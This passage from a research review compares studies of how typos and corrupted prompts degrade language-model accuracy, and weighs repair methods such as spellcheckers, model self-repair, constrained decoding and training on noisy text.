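A developer who can't change a model's internals can still try to correct the prompt. Zhu and colleagues tested a spellchecker, a prompt that takes account of possible noise, and self-repair, in which the model rewrites the text before answering. They used Llama-3.1-8B and 100 examples per condition. The accuracies below are calculated from the recovery percentages they report. On clean prompts, the model scored 0.83 on BoolQ and 0.81 on GSM8K.

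| Repair | BoolQ, keyboard noise | BoolQ, swaps | GSM8K, keyboard noise | GSM8K, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Spellchecker | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Noise-aware prompt | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Self-repair | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

The spellchecker changed the score by at most four answers in 100, which is too little to tell reliably whether it helps or hurts. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it did worse on letter swaps because it matched the jumbled letters to the wrong dictionary words.

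Self-repair had much larger effects. On GSM8K with keyboard noise, it recovered half the lost accuracy. On BoolQ, it cut accuracy from 0.73 to 0.13. Zhu and colleagues attribute this drop to the model rewriting parts of the passage that the question depended on. That can't fully explain it, because a model that had lost the passage but still answered yes or no would get roughly half the questions right. Most outputs probably contained no usable answer, perhaps because the rewriting also removed the question or the request for a yes or no.

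Rewriting the text with Llama-3.3-70B avoided this collapse. On BoolQ with keyboard noise, accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.80, compared with 0.79 on clean text. Accuracy didn't change on BoolQ with swaps or on GSM8K, where it stayed at 0.48 and 0.49, compared with 0.69 on clean text.

Zhu and colleagues also built a defence that works on individual words, without access to the clean text. It flags a word if it meets at least two of three conditions, which are that the word is rare, that a small language model assigns it a low probability, and that the tokeniser splits it into unusually many pieces. It then substitutes the most frequent dictionary word within two edits. Detection worked well, with an F1 score of 0.77 to 0.81, but the substitution restored the original word only 67% of the time. A stricter version, which allowed one edit and otherwise left the word unchanged, restored it 70% of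 the time. The repairs did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the eight combinations of model and task, and significantly lowered it in one.

These methods failed because they didn't recover the original wording. If a spellchecker restores the original text, the model receives the original tokens and computes the original attention, so the repair fixes both content and attention. The oracle contradicts the study's explanation that each repair acts on one while the other stays corrupted. A wrong substitute can even do more harm than the typo, because it hides the error.

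Some of the wording can't be recovered. A dictionary can't be used to work out that 84 should be 48, and Zhu and colleagues note that a corrector has no way to detect such errors. This would explain why even the 70B model didn't help on GSM8K, but not the mixed results on BoolQ, where few answers depend on a number.

### Why Robustness of Prompting reports gains

Other researchers have had more success with repairing prompts. Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Prompting*, used a two-stage procedure. In the first stage, a language model writes an instruction for correcting errors, based on pairs of damaged and clean questions, and a model then applies that instruction to each test question. The second stage adds worked examples and an automatically written instruction for solving the corrected question.

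GPT-3.5 averaged 84.3% on six sets of clean arithmetic problems and 77.5% when words contained jumbled or changed letters, such as "tmies" for "times". A two-stage method that first corrects the errors raised this to 82.2%, recovering 69% of the loss. Most of the gain comes from the correction. On GSM8K, correction alone raised accuracy from 69.1% to 73.8%, and adding the second stage raised it to 73.9%. Accuracy stayed at 69.1% when the model was asked to correct the errors and answer in one step.

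The tests differ from Zhu and colleagues' in ways that make repair easier. GPT-4o wrote the errors with access to the correct answer and instructions to keep each question understandable, with only one numerical answer. These conditions discourage changes such as turning 48 into 84, which random swaps can easily make. The correction instruction also came from examples of the same kind of error that the test contained, whereas developers of a deployed system wouldn't know in advance what its users will get wrong.

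Sample size also affects whether a repair's benefit can be detected. An accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 1.3 points on the 1,319 GSM8K questions that Mu and colleagues used, compared with 4.6 on 100 questions, so a four-point gain could easily go unnoticed in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. The results nearly agree where the set-ups are most alike. Self-repair recovered 50% of the loss on GSM8K with keyboard noise, and Robustness of Prompting recovered 58% of a smaller loss on the same benchmark.

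Part of the reported gain comes from giving the damaged questions a better prompt than the clean ones had, rather than from repairing the damage. On MultiArith, one of the six datasets, the method scored 95.0% on damaged questions, while GPT-3.5 scored 90.5% on clean ones. To measure repair alone, Mu and colleagues would have to test the clean questions with the same instructions and examples.

The method also seems to need a strong model to write the instructions. When GPT-3.5 wrote them instead of GPT-4o, accuracy on GSM8K was 68.6%, slightly below the 69.1% without any repair. There was little to fix in newer models. On 254 harder multiple-choice problems, letter errors reduced the number of correct answers by one for GPT-4o, two for o3-mini and seven for o1-mini.

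Mu and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary spellchecker. On simple one-equation problems with letter errors, the spellchecker lowered accuracy from 89.2% to 86.4%, while their method raised it to 95.3%. On two other tests, the spellchecker raised accuracy by about five points. They attribute its failures to correcting each word without regard to context, which agrees with what Zhu and colleagues found.

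### Repairing the output format

Some large gains are unrelated to misspelled words. In *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) added a space after "Answer:" at the end of multiple-choice questions. This lowered Gemma 3 1B's score on a test of everyday knowledge from 43% to 0%. The score returned to over 40% when they penalized every output token that wasn't on a list of permitted answers and named those answers in the prompt.

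Like GPT-4's near-zero scores in PromptRobust, the 0% suggests that the model stopped giving answers in the required form. The method fixes that problem and might also have recovered some of GPT-4's answers or the collapsed BoolQ runs, but it can't restore a word or number that a typo has removed.

### Training on corrupted text and predicting failures

Zhu and colleagues conclude that robustness has to come from training or from models that read text in smaller units. Garg and Beck tested the effect of training on a small model, whose accuracy originally fell to 50% when 40% of the numbers in a sequence were wrong. After further training on sequences with half the numbers corrupted, it could tolerate 90% corruption, and its accuracy on clean sequences barely changed (0.997 against 0.999). Training with 90% corruption reduced accuracy on clean sequences to 0.600.

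Errors in number sequences are unusually easy to overcome, because a few intact numbers are enough to work out the rule. But training cannot teach a model to recover a corrupted quantity that a GSM8K problem gives only once. Training on corrupted text also made Llama-3-8B more robust, with the clearest gains in reading comprehension and smaller gains on multiple-choice questions about science and everyday knowledge.

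When a system can't repair a prompt, it could still ask the user to check it. Garg and Beck trained a simple classifier to predict failure from a single vector, taken after the model's first layer at the end of the prompt. Given one prompt that fails and one that succeeds, the classifier assigns the higher risk to the failing one 78% of the time on average. Flagging the riskiest 10% of prompts would catch 16% to 33% of the failures, depending on the model, and 58% to 77% of the flagged prompts would fail.

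These figures pool prompts with 10% to 100% of the text corrupted, so part of the classifier's success may come from recognizing heavily damaged prompts, which a person could also spot. A test restricted to prompts with one or two typos would better reflect what an ordinary user types.
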